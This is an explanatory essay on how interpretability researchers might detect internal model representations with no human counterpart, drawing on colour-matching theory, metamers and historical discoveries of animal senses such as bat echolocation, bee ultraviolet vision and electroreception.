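# Detecting representational dimensions in models that humans lack

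## What counts as a dimension that humans lack

Many animals sense things that people do not. Bees see ultraviolet light, some fish sense electric fields and some birds have a magnetic compass (Chittka and Brockmann, 2005, *Perception Space*). Biologists established these abilities without sharing the animals' experience. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside artificial neural networks, face a similar problem. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them, and researchers mostly search these numbers for things they already have words for, such as sentiment, truth or refusal. It is an open question whether models also represent properties that match no human concept. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, call such internal distinctions "xeno-representations" and propose a programme for finding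 them.

A search for dimensions that models have and humans lack needs a definition of what it means to lack a dimension. The clearest definition comes from colour vision, where the idea is exact and a simple experiment measures it.

### Dimensions in colour vision

Light entering the eye is a mixture of wavelengths, and recording its power every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700 takes 31 numbers. In daylight, the human eye reduces these to three, one for each class of cone, the receptor cells behind colour vision. Brainard and Stockman, in *Colorimetry*, describe a cone as in effect a photon counter. Wavelength changes the chance that the cone absorbs a photon, but every absorbed photon has the same effect. A dim light at a wavelength the cone absorbs well can therefore produce the same signal as a bright light at a wavelength it absorbs poorly. A single cone cannot distinguish colours, and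 people see colour only because the nervous system compares signals from the three classes.

The colour-matching experiment measures how much information survives. An observer sees a test light beside a mixture of fixed "primary" lights and adjusts the intensities of the primaries until the two sides look the same. A person with normal vision can match any test light with three primaries, as long as no two of the primaries can be mixed to match the third. (Sometimes the observer has to add one primary to the test side, which counts as a negative amount.) The dimensionality of colour vision is the smallest number of primaries that can match any test light, which is three for people.

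The number of dimensions an animal perceives depends on more than how many receptor types it has. Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues (2020), in *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, stress that the types must also interact, meaning that the nervous system compares their outputs. An animal with two interacting cone types is a dichromat. It can discriminate lightness and one dimension of hue and saturation, and mixtures of two primaries can match every colour it sees. People are trichromats. Birds have four cone types, and behavioural experiments, including this team's own with hummingbirds, support the view that they are tetrachromats. In smell, anatomy and perception can differ widely. The first smell centre in a honeybee's brain has 160 separate relay units, yet Chittka and Brockmann report that three axes explain much of how similar bees find different odours.

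Counting an animal's colour receptor types does not show which dimensions it has. Bees have three types, as people do, but theirs are most sensitive to ultraviolet, blue and green, so bees respond to ultraviolet light that people cannot see.

### A worked example

Metamers are physically different lights that look identical to an observer. Suppose that light came in only three wavelength bands, so that three numbers described it completely, and that a person had two receptors. Receptor A adds up bands 1 and 2, and receptor B adds up bands 2 and 3, so the matrix for the human response has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The table shows four lights, along with the reading of an extra receptor C, which some animal might have, that responds only to band 1.

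| Light (bands 1, 2, 3) | Receptor A | Receptor B | Receptor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 2) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| (3, 2, 3) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| (0, 5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All four lights look the same to the person, even the last two, which have no band in common. This is because the human matrix sends the difference between the first two lights, (1, −1, 1), to (0, 0). The set of all differences that a matrix sends to zero is its null space, which here consists of the multiples of (1, −1, 1). Adding any of them to a light changes the light but not the response of either human receptor. Brainard and Stockman describe this as a way to produce many metamers. They report that such differences were once called "metameric blacks" because they have the same effect on the observer as no light at all.

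A difference of this kind always has negative energy somewhere in the spectrum (Wandell, 2015), as it does in band 2 here, so it cannot be a light by itself. An experimenter therefore has to show two ordinary lights that differ along the missing dimension and ask whether the subject can tell them apart.

Receptor C can tell the metamers apart, and with all three receptors no metamers remain. Many other third receptors would have added nothing. For example, one that weighted the bands 1, 2 and 1 would read 10 for each of the four lights, because its reading is the sum of A's and B's. So a system has a dimension that people lack when it responds to a difference in the null space of the human response, not merely when it has an additional or unfamiliar sensor.

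Brainard and Stockman cite a proof by Horn that the rule holds for any two visual systems, including cameras, nonhuman eyes and people with anomalous colour vision. Unless the second system's sensitivities are a linear transformation of the first's, some pair of lights will look the same to the first and different to the second. The comparison has to be made in both directions, because a bee and a person each distinguish some lights that the other confuses.

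### What plays the part of receptors in a model

A neural network processes its input in successive layers, and the numbers it computes at each layer are called activations. If two inputs produce the same activations throughout a layer, nothing computed from that layer alone can distinguish them, just as the brain cannot recover information that the cones discarded.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly model a feature as a direction in the space of activations and measure its strength by projecting the activations onto that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. It also describes the hypothesis that networks use nearly perpendicular directions to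 store many more features than a layer has activations. If so, the number of activations would not indicate how many properties the model tracks. The survey defines a "concept" so that it need not have a natural human description, but uses "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts. A search for dimensions that humans lack needs a broader definition of "feature" that also covers representations of concepts humans can't interpret.

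A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. A researcher labels inputs with and without the property, then checks whether the trained probe can sort new ones. Success shows that the activations contain information about the property. Because the method starts from labels, it finds only properties that somebody could already specify.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained, without labels, to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Standard training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature responds to.

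In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations, for example by removing or amplifying a feature, and measure how the output changes. Unlike a probe, an intervention can show that the model uses a feature. Pierucci and colleagues cite a direction associated with refusal. Removing it made a model refuse much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more.

Metamers also apply to models. *MAME* (2025) defines them for any system, human or artificial, as physically different inputs that the system processes as equivalent. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) defines a model metamer as an image that differs from a reference image but produces the same activations at a chosen layer of a network. The null space does not transfer literally, because neither human perception as a whole nor a deep network is a single matrix, but there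 can still be pairs of inputs that one system responds to identically and the other responds to differently.

Evidence for a dimension that humans lack has to begin with human metamers, which are stimuli that people cannot tell apart, and show that the model's activations for them differ. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments that began with model metamers instead. Feather and colleagues adjusted images until a vision model's activations matched those for a reference picture, and then asked people to sort the results into 16 categories. Images matched at deep layers looked like noise, and people scored near chance. This is strong evidence of a mismatch, but in the opposite direction, because people see a difference that the model's activations do not reflect.

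### Three cases that need different evidence

People can lack a dimension in one strict sense and two looser senses, and a test that establishes one of these provides little evidence about the others.

In the strict sense, humans lack a dimension when they cannot tell apart inputs that differ only along it. Examples are the lights in the table and two flowers that differ only in the ultraviolet. The evidence is a discrimination test that controls every other cue, in which people perform at chance on pairs that differ along the candidate dimension while the animal or model responds differently to the two inputs. People need an instrument to get the missing information, because an explanation cannot supply it.

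People may also tell the inputs apart easily but have no concept that groups them as the model does. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that activates when a character in a dialogue makes a false promise, when a piece of music sets up an ending and then avoids it, when a legal rule turns out to have an exception, and when a branch late in a program alters its result. "Expectation violation" comes close, but the feature might track something narrower. People would pass a discrimination test, so the relevant test is whether they can sort new inputs by whether they activate the feature, and whether any written description predicts which ones do. If people and descriptions keep failing while the feature stays stable, the case that humans lack the concept grows stronger, but it remains provisional because someone may later find a better description.

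A missing word is weak evidence that people lack a dimension. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, where English has one. English speakers can still see the difference and describe it in two words.

Near misses are probably more common than clean examples. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined how 36 SAEs represent the 26 letters of the alphabet. The learned concept approximately matched the human one in only 5% of the 936 SAE-letter combinations. The most common result, at 55%, was a concept that included almost every token (word or piece of a word) it should have but was 2.7 times too large. The extra tokens had the letter somewhere near the start. Anyone can understand "the letter near the start", but the obvious label would still have been wrong.

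The remaining possibility is that people have the parts but not the combination. For example, a person could work out the reading of the receptor with weights 1, 2 and 1 from A and B, but may never have thought to do so. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for new concepts in the chess program AlphaZero and found that many of them combined familiar chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. A feature would belong to this case if a rule written in existing vocabulary predicted it on fresh inputs and people could apply the rule once they heard it. Pierucci and colleagues do not count such combinations as xeno-representations. Their example is the mermaid, which nobody has met but anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand.

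The difference between a missing concept and a missing combination of familiar concepts is a matter of degree. A real network has finitely many internal states, so a long enough list could in principle describe any property of them, as Pierucci and colleagues accept. The test is whether a short description exists. A rule with two parts is a combination of familiar concepts, like a mermaid, but a person could not remember and apply a rule with four hundred exceptions.

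People can easily miss a faint change to an image's pixels, but a reader who compares two passages of text character by character can nearly always find where they differ. A same-or-different test will therefore almost never show a human limit in a study of a language model. Readers may still be unable to sort passages by a statistical regularity spread across them. Experimenters should give readers practice with feedback before drawing conclusions, because a reader who fails at first and then learns to sort the passages had access to the information all along.

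### Human space and machine space

Interpretability researchers often draw two overlapping regions, H for what humans represent and M for what a machine represents. The overlap contains what both represent, H−M what only humans represent, and M−H what only the machine represents. The picture comes from Been Kim, whose 2022 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Beyond interpretability*, argued for a language that would let people learn from AI systems. Schut and colleagues criticize most work for trying to force everything in M into the overlap, and they argue that the value for human learning lies in M−H.

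The definition of H varies between papers. Schut and colleagues use H roughly for what humans know, and they put both new concepts and new connections between old concepts in M−H. Pierucci and colleagues define H as the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. Under their definition, a human idea that the model lacks falls outside both sets, and new connections between familiar ideas belong in H. The same chess concept could therefore belong to M−H under the first definition and to H under the second.

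Treating human and machine concepts as sets also implies a sharper boundary than the evidence supports. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, observe that a machine's notion of sentiment differs from a human one. It seems arbitrary to place that notion inside or outside the overlap, and the letter concepts raise the same difficulty.

H can also grow. Schut and colleagues taught some of AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters, and they conclude that its additional knowledge is not beyond human grasp. Pierucci and colleagues say they are looking for something stronger, which they contrast with cases that never require a concept humans are "incapable of representing". But their formal definition requires only that no adequate human concept be available. An experiment can show that people today, or a given group of them, have no concept that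 fits a feature, but it is hard to see how one could show that they never will.

### What a claim to a new sense asserts

Biologists faced the problem of definition first. The star-nosed mole has a ring of fleshy tentacles around its nose, and scientists disagreed over whether the organ detected electricity, chemicals or touch. Ken Catania and others concluded that it detected touch. Drawing on this dispute, Keeley (2013) asks in *Nonhuman Animal Senses* how we should decide which senses an organism has and, when scientists announce a new one, "what is the theoretical content of this claim?" He calls this the star-nosed mole problem.

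His own answer, from an earlier paper that *What counts as touch* quotes, sets four conditions. The animal needs a suitably wired sense organ, and the organ must respond to an identifiable physical class of energy, serve behaviour towards that energy, and have a history of being dedicated to that job. The first three translate readily to a model, where a researcher can ask where in the activations a feature sits, which property of the input it follows, and whether the output depends on it. The fourth is harder to test, because the researcher would have to show that training shaped the feature for that use and did not leave it behind as a by-product. The mole's nose was a very strange organ, but the sense turned out to be one that people have, so a feature that nobody can label at first may also turn out to be ordinary.

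Gray (2012) explains that Keeley's account drops two traditional criteria for telling senses apart, the qualities proper to each sense (as colour is to sight) and the character of the experience. Ross objects in *Common sense about qualities and senses* that Keeley has not shown that we can tell senses apart without qualitative properties. If Ross is right, physical and behavioural tests alone cannot establish a new sense, though they can still establish a new dimension, which is a smaller claim. For example, a fourth cone type adds a dimension of colour to a bird's sight without giving the bird a new sense.

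Evidence that an animal or model has a dimension humans lack does not show what having that dimension is like. Thomas Nagel argued in his 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" that people may be unable to imagine parts of another creature's experience even when they have objective knowledge of the creature. Keeley remarks that echolocation inspired the essay, but that the essay is not really about echolocation as a sense. Chittka and Brockmann grant that people cannot imagine perceiving through another animal's sense organs, but they still map how bees perceive colours and odours, with distances that predict which ones bees will confuse. Even for humans, Brainard and Stockman note, colour-matching measurements do not directly predict colour sensation, so two observers can agree on every match without the data showing how red looks to either of them. Finding that a model separates inputs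 that people confuse would likewise not show whether the model experiences anything, and Pierucci and colleagues accordingly confine their argument to representation.

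## How biologists came to suspect senses that humans lack

Aristotle listed five senses: sight, hearing, smell, taste and touch. According to Keeley, he thought no others were possible, so other animals' senses could differ from ours only in being more powerful. Aristotle knew of the torpedo, a Mediterranean ray that made fishermen's arms feel heavy as they hauled in their nets. But he had no concept of electricity, and could conclude only that the fish was very odd.

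Because introspection could not reveal senses that humans lack, biologists found echolocation, ultraviolet sensitivity, polarisation vision and the electric sense by noticing something in an animal that familiar senses did not seem to explain. They then had to rule out the familiar senses one at a time, and other scientists did not always accept the result.

### Bats

In 1793 the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani saw a captive owl crash into the walls of his room after the candle went out. He tried the same with bats and found that darkness did not trouble them. History of Information's *Lazaro Spallanzani Discovers Echolocation or Biosonar* quotes this story from a 1958 book by the zoologist Donald Griffin.

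Spallanzani first supposed that the bats saw by light too faint for him to see. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Vespertilio* (1797) describes how he tested the idea. He put close-fitting hoods on the bats and they stopped flying, but a hood of very light material had the same effect, so he blamed the constraint rather than the loss of light. He then gummed the bats' eyes shut, covered them with leather discs, and finally blinded the animals. They still flew from room to room without touching the door frame.

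Spallanzani decided that the bats' other four senses could not make up for the loss of sight. He suspected that they had a sense humans lack, and the title of his letters, published in 1794, refers to the "suspicion of a new sense". Louis Jurine repeated the work in Geneva. His *Experiments on bats deprived of sight* (1798) describes how blinded bats flew between willow twigs hung six inches apart without brushing them. When he stretched out a net with a hole in it, a blinded bat searched the whole net, found the hole and flew through.

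Jurine then dissected some bats and found very large hearing organs, well supplied with nerves, so he began blocking bats' ears. One horseshoe bat with its ears full of wet tinder still flew tolerably well, but after he blinded it too, it struck the ceiling and the twigs. Its sight had made up for much of the lost hearing, so blocking its ears alone would have made hearing look unimportant.

According to the University of Bristol's *The Discovery of Biosonar*, Spallanzani used ear plugs that held tiny brass tubes to answer the objection that plugs simply distressed the bats. All the bats had something uncomfortable in their ears, but only those with open tubes could hear. Oxford University Press' *Echolocation* reports that these bats flew normally, while bats whose tubes were full of wax lost their way.

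The idea that bats found their way by hearing was hard to accept because nobody could hear anything for them to listen to. Georges Cuvier, the leading naturalist of the day, instead attributed their flight to an advanced sense of touch, with the wing membrane as its main organ. He had no evidence for this, and Spallanzani had already coated bats in varnish and flour paste without impairing their flight. Yet Cuvier's view prevailed for more than a century, according to the University of Bristol account. Oxford University Press attributes the disbelief partly to the fact that people did not generally understand that animals might sense what humans cannot.

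In 1908 the American zoologist Walter Hahn covered bats' wings with vaseline, and they flew as skilfully as before. He also measured how well they avoided vertical wires. *Foundational discoveries of behavioral skills*, a history by a biologist who worked in Griffin's laboratory, quotes his conclusion that "the sixth sense of bats is located in the inner ear". Four years later the inventor Hiram Maxim, prompted by the loss of the Titanic, proposed that ships should find icebergs by low-frequency sound. He thought that bats found obstacles similarly, using the sound of their wingbeats. In *A New System for Preventing Collisions at Sea* he credited them with an organ that "does not resemble any other known organ of sense". Maxim's mistake was the opposite of Cuvier's, since the bats were using an ordinary organ, the ear, to detect a signal outside the human range.

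Hartridge pointed out in 1920 that small obstacles would barely reflect low-frequency sound, and suggested that bats called at frequencies too high for people to hear. *Neural Processing of Naturalistic Echolocation Signals in Bats* notes that nobody could test this until the physicist George Washington Pierce built an ultrasound detector about two decades later. Pierce was using it to study grasshoppers. Griffin (1998) recalls in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* that he might never have heard of Pierce if two acquaintances had not suggested trying the detector on bats.

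The detector clicked and rattled whenever Griffin's caged bats were active, and controls showed that the sound did not come from claws on the wire. But it picked up almost nothing when the bats flew around the room, so Pierce and Griffin reported in 1938 that bats produce ultrasound and did not claim that they steer by it. Griffin and a fellow student, Robert Galambos, later found that the detector had missed the calls because both the calls and the detector were directional. The experimenter had to point the detector straight at an approaching bat.

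Galambos also recorded electrical responses from bats' ears at frequencies up to 98 kilohertz, far above the human limit of about 20. To test whether the calls mattered, the two students tied bats' mouths shut and sealed them with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. The bats were completely disoriented until a tiny crack opened in the seal. This showed that they needed to call as well as hear, which ruled out both touch and Maxim's wingbeats as explanations.

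Sven Dijkgraaf, working in the German-occupied Netherlands without equipment for detecting ultrasound, independently reached the same conclusion after noticing faint ticking sounds as bats flew past. An audible clue had come much earlier, when Alexander von Humboldt heard oilbirds clicking noisily as they flew about a cave in Venezuela. *Echolocation in Oilbirds and swiftlets* suggests that connecting his birds with Spallanzani's bats could have advanced the subject by about 135 years.

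Griffin thought of echolocation only as a collision warning system until 1951, when he took recording equipment into the field and found that bats also used it to catch insects. He wrote that "our scientific imaginations had simply failed to consider" the possibility. Some blind people also echolocate, using audible sounds to find objects, a skill Griffin reviewed in his 1958 book. Humans therefore don't lack echolocation itself, but they can't hear in the range that most bats use.

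### Ultraviolet light

By the 1880s, physicists had known for about eighty years that sunlight includes rays beyond the violet. The French zoologist Paul Bert concluded from experiments with water fleas that all animals see the same range of wavelengths as people. John Lubbock, an English banker and naturalist, doubted it. He knew that ants carry their young to a darker place when someone uncovers their nest, and he used this habit to test what ants perceive as dark.

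Lubbock, in *Observations on Ants, Bees, and Wasps* (1881), describes using an electric lamp and a prism to cast a spectrum onto an ants' nest. He located part of the ultraviolet with paper steeped in thalline, a chemical that glows green under it. The ants removed their pupae from the ultraviolet first, even when the pupae in the violet were closer to the dark space where the ants were taking them.

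Some early trials puzzled Lubbock. He had cast two spectra side by side and expected the ants to put their pupae in the gap between them, but several times they chose the red and yellow light instead. He later reasoned that the ultraviolet probably reached further than the glowing paper showed, so the gap was not dark to the ants. When he used a purer spectrum that shone straight down, with less stray light, the ants put most of the pupae in the dark just beyond the red.

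He then tested whether the ants were avoiding heat or brightness, which would require no new sensitivity. He lit half a nest with a magnesium spark, which is rich in ultraviolet, and the other half with a yellow sodium flame. The ants carried the pupae to the sodium side. They did so again when he put a water screen in front of the flame and a thermometer showed no difference between the halves, and even when he made the magnesium light so faint that he could hardly see the pupae in it.

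Ants also avoided violet glass, which suggested that they might dislike violet itself. To test this, Lubbock used carbon bisulphide, a liquid that looks as clear as water to people but blocks ultraviolet. When he gave the ants a bottle of it and a similar bottle of water, they gathered under the bisulphide. When he placed a layer of it over the violet glass, which blocked the ultraviolet but let the violet light through, they stopped avoiding the glass and divided themselves fairly evenly between it and an orange solution.

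Lubbock went on to infer that ultraviolet must appear to ants as a separate colour "of which we can form no idea" (quoted in Yong, *How Science Came To See Ultraviolet Light In Animals*, 2022). His evidence, that ants move their pupae out of ultraviolet, showed only that they are sensitive to it, and they might perceive it only as brightness. In the 1920s Alfred Kühn trained bees to look for sugar water in ultraviolet light, so their response was more than a reflex to flee it. Menzel and Daumer (2025), in *Karl von Frisch*, credit Kühn with discovering that bees perceive wavelengths from 300 to 400 nanometres. It took Karl Daumer's colour-mixing experiments in the 1950s to show that ultraviolet is part of bees' colour vision.

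For a century afterwards, biologists kept underestimating how common the ability was. According to Yong, they first believed that ultraviolet vision was very rare, then that many animals had it but mammals did not, and then that among mammals, only small ones did. Researchers have since found that reindeer, dogs, cats and pigs detect ultraviolet. Most people do not, because the lens of the eye blocks it before it reaches the retina. People who have lost a lens can see it as a whitish blue, as the painter Claude Monet apparently did after an operation at 82.

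### Polarised light

Light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel. In direct sunlight they vibrate equally in all of these directions, but the air scatters sunlight so that vibration in one direction is strongest in each part of the blue sky. This polarisation forms a regular pattern around the sun. People are almost blind to it, though with practice many can see a faint yellowish smudge.

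The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch was led to study polarised light by his work on the honeybee's waggle dance, in which a returning forager signals to other bees where she found food. On a vertical comb in a dark hive, the dance's angle from straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun. If the comb lies flat under an open sky, the dancer points straight towards the food. A person would naturally assume that she uses the sun itself to find the direction.

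In the late 1940s von Frisch found that bees could direct their dances without seeing the sun, as long as they could see a small patch of blue sky. When cloud covered the patch, the dances lost their direction. To a human, such a patch looks nearly uniform and gives no hint of where the sun is. Physicists had known since the early nineteenth century that skylight is polarised, so von Frisch laid a sheet of polarising filter over the comb and rotated it. The bees changed the direction of their dances to match. Humans see the sky get lighter or darker when such a filter rotates, but a change in overall brightness could not have given the bees a new bearing.

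The sheet polariser, then a fairly recent invention, let von Frisch change just the light's polarisation by turning the sheet. Biologists already knew that bees could navigate by the sun. Menzel and Daumer describe the polarisation pattern as part of the same orientation system as the sun compass and the bee's internal clock.

### Electric fields

Some fish, such as the torpedo, use electric shocks to stun prey or defend themselves. Other fish have electric organs too weak for either purpose. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin included electric organs among the special difficulties for his theory. It was hard to see what use a weak organ could be, or how a strong one could have evolved from it.

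Hans Lissmann, a zoologist at Cambridge, noticed that the African fish *Gymnarchus niloticus* swam backwards as easily as forwards without bumping into things. Its eyes are poor and do not face backwards. It might have been feeling its way with its tail or sensing pressure waves in the water. Lissmann put electrodes in the water, connected them to an amplifier and an oscilloscope, and in 1951 reported that the fish continuously gave off weak electrical pulses. An object that conducts electricity better or worse than the surrounding water distorts the field these pulses create, so a fish that could sense the distortion could detect the object.

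The pulses alone did not prove that the fish sensed anything, so Lissmann and Kenneth Machin trained fish to choose between porous pots that looked the same but had contents with different electrical properties. The fish learned to tell the pots apart, and neither sight nor touch could explain how, since the difference was hidden inside.

### Organs assigned to the wrong sense

In 1678, in a book about the torpedo ray, the Italian anatomist Stefano Lorenzini described jelly-filled tubes that open through pores in the fish's skin. Sharks and other rays have them too. Biologists now call them the ampullae of Lorenzini, but for nearly three centuries nobody knew what they were for. Twentieth-century physiologists recorded from the nerves and found that the organs responded to changes in temperature. Later work found that they also responded to pressure, and each finding suggested a sense that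 humans also have.

Those responses were real but a poor guide to what the organ is for. Around 1960 R. W. Murray showed that the ampullae also respond to extremely weak voltages. Adrianus Kalmijn then buried a flatfish under sand in a chamber of agar, a jelly that keeps in smells but lets electric fields through, and sharks still found it. A pair of buried electrodes that imitated the flatfish's field also attracted them. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake if they label a feature after the first familiar input that activates it.

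The semicircular canals are a more awkward example because people have the sense they serve. These fluid-filled loops lie in the inner ear next to the cochlea, the organ of hearing, and anatomists long assumed that they served hearing too. Keeley relates that people had known about vertigo since ancient times but had no organ to connect it with. In the 1820s the French physiologist Flourens damaged the canals of pigeons, doves and rabbits and watched how this affected their movements. The experiment might have revealed the sense of balance, but Ernst Mach, who later studied balance by spinning people in a special chair, complained that Flourens preferred to interpret the disturbed movements as a reaction to painful sounds.

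Mach considered Alois Kreidl's experiment with magnets on crustaceans the most convincing evidence for a sense of balance. Comparisons with other animals were thus needed to establish a sense that every healthy person uses when standing up. Not all cultures assumed there were five senses. Keeley points out that the Anlo-Ewe of West Africa count balance as a basic sense alongside sight and hearing.

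### Routes to a candidate

Spallanzani and Lissmann both began with an animal's ability that nothing known could explain. The equivalent in a model is a task that it still performs well after researchers have removed every cue they can name. This is a useful starting point because the animal or model is clearly using some information. But the explanation may turn out to be ordinary, like the faint light that Spallanzani first suspected, so most of the work is ruling out alternatives.

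Researchers can also start from a component with no known function, as biologists did with the ampullae and the weak electric organs. In a model, this could be an SAE feature that activates consistently but whose activations no proposed label predicts. Nearly three hundred years passed between Lorenzini's description of the ampullae and Murray's recordings, which suggests how hard it is to learn a component's function until somebody thinks of the right stimulus to try.

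Physicists had measured ultraviolet and polarised light long before biologists showed that animals used them. Researchers could likewise choose a statistical pattern in text that they can measure but readers do not notice, and test whether a model's activations change with it. This route is the easiest to turn into an experiment because researchers can vary the signal themselves, but it cannot lead to a signal that nobody has thought of measuring.

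Chance also played a part, because Griffin found the bats' calls with a machine that Pierce was using to study insects. Similarly, a probe or SAE trained for one study may respond to something the researchers were not looking for. Accidents with instruments can also show that humans sense more than was assumed. During the Second World War, Griffin worked on night-vision equipment that used an infrared searchlight, which should have been invisible according to textbooks, but the people it was aimed at could see a dark red glow.

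The instruments in these stories converted a signal into something people could perceive: clicks from Pierce's detector, a green glow on Lubbock's paper, a trace on Lissmann's oscilloscope. According to Keeley, biologists say that an organism *detects* a stimulus if it can respond to it by any means, but *receives* it only if it has dedicated structures for doing so. A person with night-vision goggles therefore detects infrared but does not receive it. Similarly, a change in a model's activations is at first only evidence that the model detects a stimulus.

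An instrument can also miss part of the signal it was meant to detect. Lubbock's paper did not show how far the ultraviolet extended, and Pierce's detector missed most calls of flying bats until Griffin and Galambos aimed it properly. If a probe or an SAE finds nothing unusual in a model, the tool may be insensitive or pointed at the wrong layer.

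## How behavioural tests establish a perceptual dimension

Lubbock's ants carried their pupae out of ultraviolet light, but they might have perceived it only as brightness. To show that a signal adds a dimension to an animal's perception, researchers have to show that the animal can tell apart two stimuli that differ in that signal and in nothing else it could use. The discrimination test does this, usually in five steps:

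1. Train the animal to expect food at one stimulus.
2. Offer that stimulus beside an alternative without food, and record which one the animal chooses.
3. Remove or scramble every other cue, such as brightness, position and the smell of the food.
4. Run a null control with two identical stimuli, to find out how often animals pick the "right" one when there is nothing to discriminate.
5. Repeat the test with many pairs, to map which stimuli the animal separates and which it confuses.

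Biologists worked out this procedure over about a century, mostly while arguing about colour. Brightness was the cue that caused the most trouble at first.

### Whether bees see colour

In the 1880s Lubbock put drops of honey on coloured cards, and honeybees learned to return to the right colour. According to *Animal colour vision* (Kelber, Vorobyev and Osorio, 2003), this was good evidence that bees see colour, but it did not rule out that they were using brightness. A blue card and a yellow card are different shades of grey in a black-and-white photograph, and a colour-blind bee could have learned the shade.

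Carl von Hess, an eye specialist in Munich, let bees move freely in the light of a spectrum. They gathered in the part that looks brightest to a totally colour-blind person, so he concluded that bees, like other invertebrates and fish, were colour-blind.

Von Frisch answered him in 1914 with an experiment that the ant researcher Auguste Forel had proposed a few years earlier. *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee* (Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel, 2014) describes how he trained bees to find sugar water on a coloured card, then took the sugar away and laid the card among grey cards, at first in 30 shades and later in 15. The bees went to the coloured card. If they had learned only how bright it was, they would have confused it with one of the greys.

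The argument works because a single receptor type cannot separate wavelength from intensity. For an animal with only one type, every colour must therefore match some shade of grey. Von Frisch offered the whole range of greys, so he did not need to know which shade would match.

His experiment also supplied an operational definition of colour vision as the ability to distinguish lights by their mixture of wavelengths, regardless of intensity. The definition doesn't depend on what the animal experiences, so anyone can test for colour vision by counting visits.

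Hess's observations may have been sound even though his conclusion was wrong. His bees were moving towards light, whereas von Frisch's were looking for food. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues mention an argument that bees moving towards light add together the signals from all three of their receptor types, which would discard the differences between them. If so, a bee could see colour and show no sign of it in Hess's apparatus. A negative result may mean only that the animal doesn't use the information in the task the experimenter chose.

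A grey-card test needs steps between the greys small enough for one of them to match the coloured card in brightness. A card that looks grey to people may also not be neutral to an animal that sees a different range of wavelengths. Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system of stomatopod*, had to abandon one of their controls because their "neutral" filters hardly dimmed light at the far red end of the spectrum.

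Lubbock had found a way to avoid matching brightness, although he used it on water fleas and not on bees. Water fleas swim towards light. He gave them a choice between yellow light and a white light that was more intense at every wavelength, and they preferred the yellow. The white light would have stimulated any receptor more strongly, so a simple attraction to brightness could not explain the choice.

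### Daumer's mixtures

The grey-card test shows that an animal perceives something besides brightness, but not how many dimensions its colour vision has. To find that number in bees, Karl Daumer in the 1950s used colour-mixing methods from human vision research. He trained bees individually, whereas earlier researchers had mostly tested them in groups, and he controlled his lights much more carefully.

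He looked for matches as well as differences. He mixed light at 360 and 490 nanometres and compared the mixture with a white that included ultraviolet, to test whether bees saw the mixture as colourless. He also found that bees could not distinguish a mixture of two lights that people would call blue and yellow from a single light of intermediate wavelength. Three primary lights were enough for such matches, so he concluded that bees are trichromats. Later recordings from single cells in the bee's eye confirmed this.

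If a bee can tell apart lights that differ only in wavelength, its colour vision has at least a certain number of dimensions, but it might have more. Matches, which are lights the bee fails to tell apart, set the upper limit. Establishing the exact number therefore requires both kinds of result, and the experimenter has to be sure that the bee was trying when it failed.

In Daumer's best-known result, bees distinguished a mixture of ultraviolet and yellow light from either light alone, and distinguished mixtures with different proportions from each other. If ultraviolet only added brightness for bees, adding it to a yellow light would have the same effect as turning the yellow light up.

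No single wavelength looks like this mixture to a bee, because the mixture stimulates the receptors at the two ends of the bee's range and has little effect on the one in the middle. The human equivalent is purple, which stimulates the blue and red cones but not the green ones between them, so there is no purple in a rainbow. Vision researchers call such colours nonspectral and nicknamed the bee's version "bee purple".

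### Hummingbirds

People have one nonspectral colour, purple, but an animal with four cone types could have five: purple, and ultraviolet combined with red, green, yellow or purple. Each June from 2016 to 2018, Stoddard and colleagues tested whether wild broad-tailed hummingbirds in the Colorado mountains could discriminate these colours.

The team built two tubes, each containing an ultraviolet, a blue, a green and a red LED behind a diffuser that blended their light into one even colour. The tubes stood on tripods about a metre apart, each with a saucer. One colour marked sugar solution and the other plain water. An observer about ten metres away recorded which tube each arriving bird visited first.

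Hummingbirds are good at remembering where food is, so the researchers swapped the two set-ups after every trial, which lasted for 25 visits or 15 minutes. In 16 of the 19 experiments, they matched the brightness of the lights by equalising the calculated response of the birds' double cones, a separate type of receptor that probably handles brightness. Ultraviolet light barely stimulates double cones, so in the other three they equalised the response of the ultraviolet-sensitive cones instead, which makes it harder to rule out that the birds used brightness to tell those lights apart.

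The null controls used two identical lights. If the birds had been smelling the sugar or copying one another, they would have kept finding it in these controls.

The 19 experiments, of which six checked the method and 13 tested nonspectral colours, recorded over 6,000 visits. Most of the birds were unmarked and new ones kept arriving, so at any moment some visitors had learned the task and others had not. The team therefore used a statistical model that treats the visits as a mixture of choices by naive and experienced birds. In the model, naive birds choose at random, apart from any preference for the left or right feeder, and experienced birds have an additional tendency to choose the rewarded colour. The score is the estimated probability that an experienced bird picks the rewarded colour, so a perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

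| Pair of lights | Mean score | Range with at least 99% support |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 0.79 | above 0.65 |
| Nonspectral colours | 0.83 | above 0.75 |
| Identical lights | 0.58 | below 0.67 |

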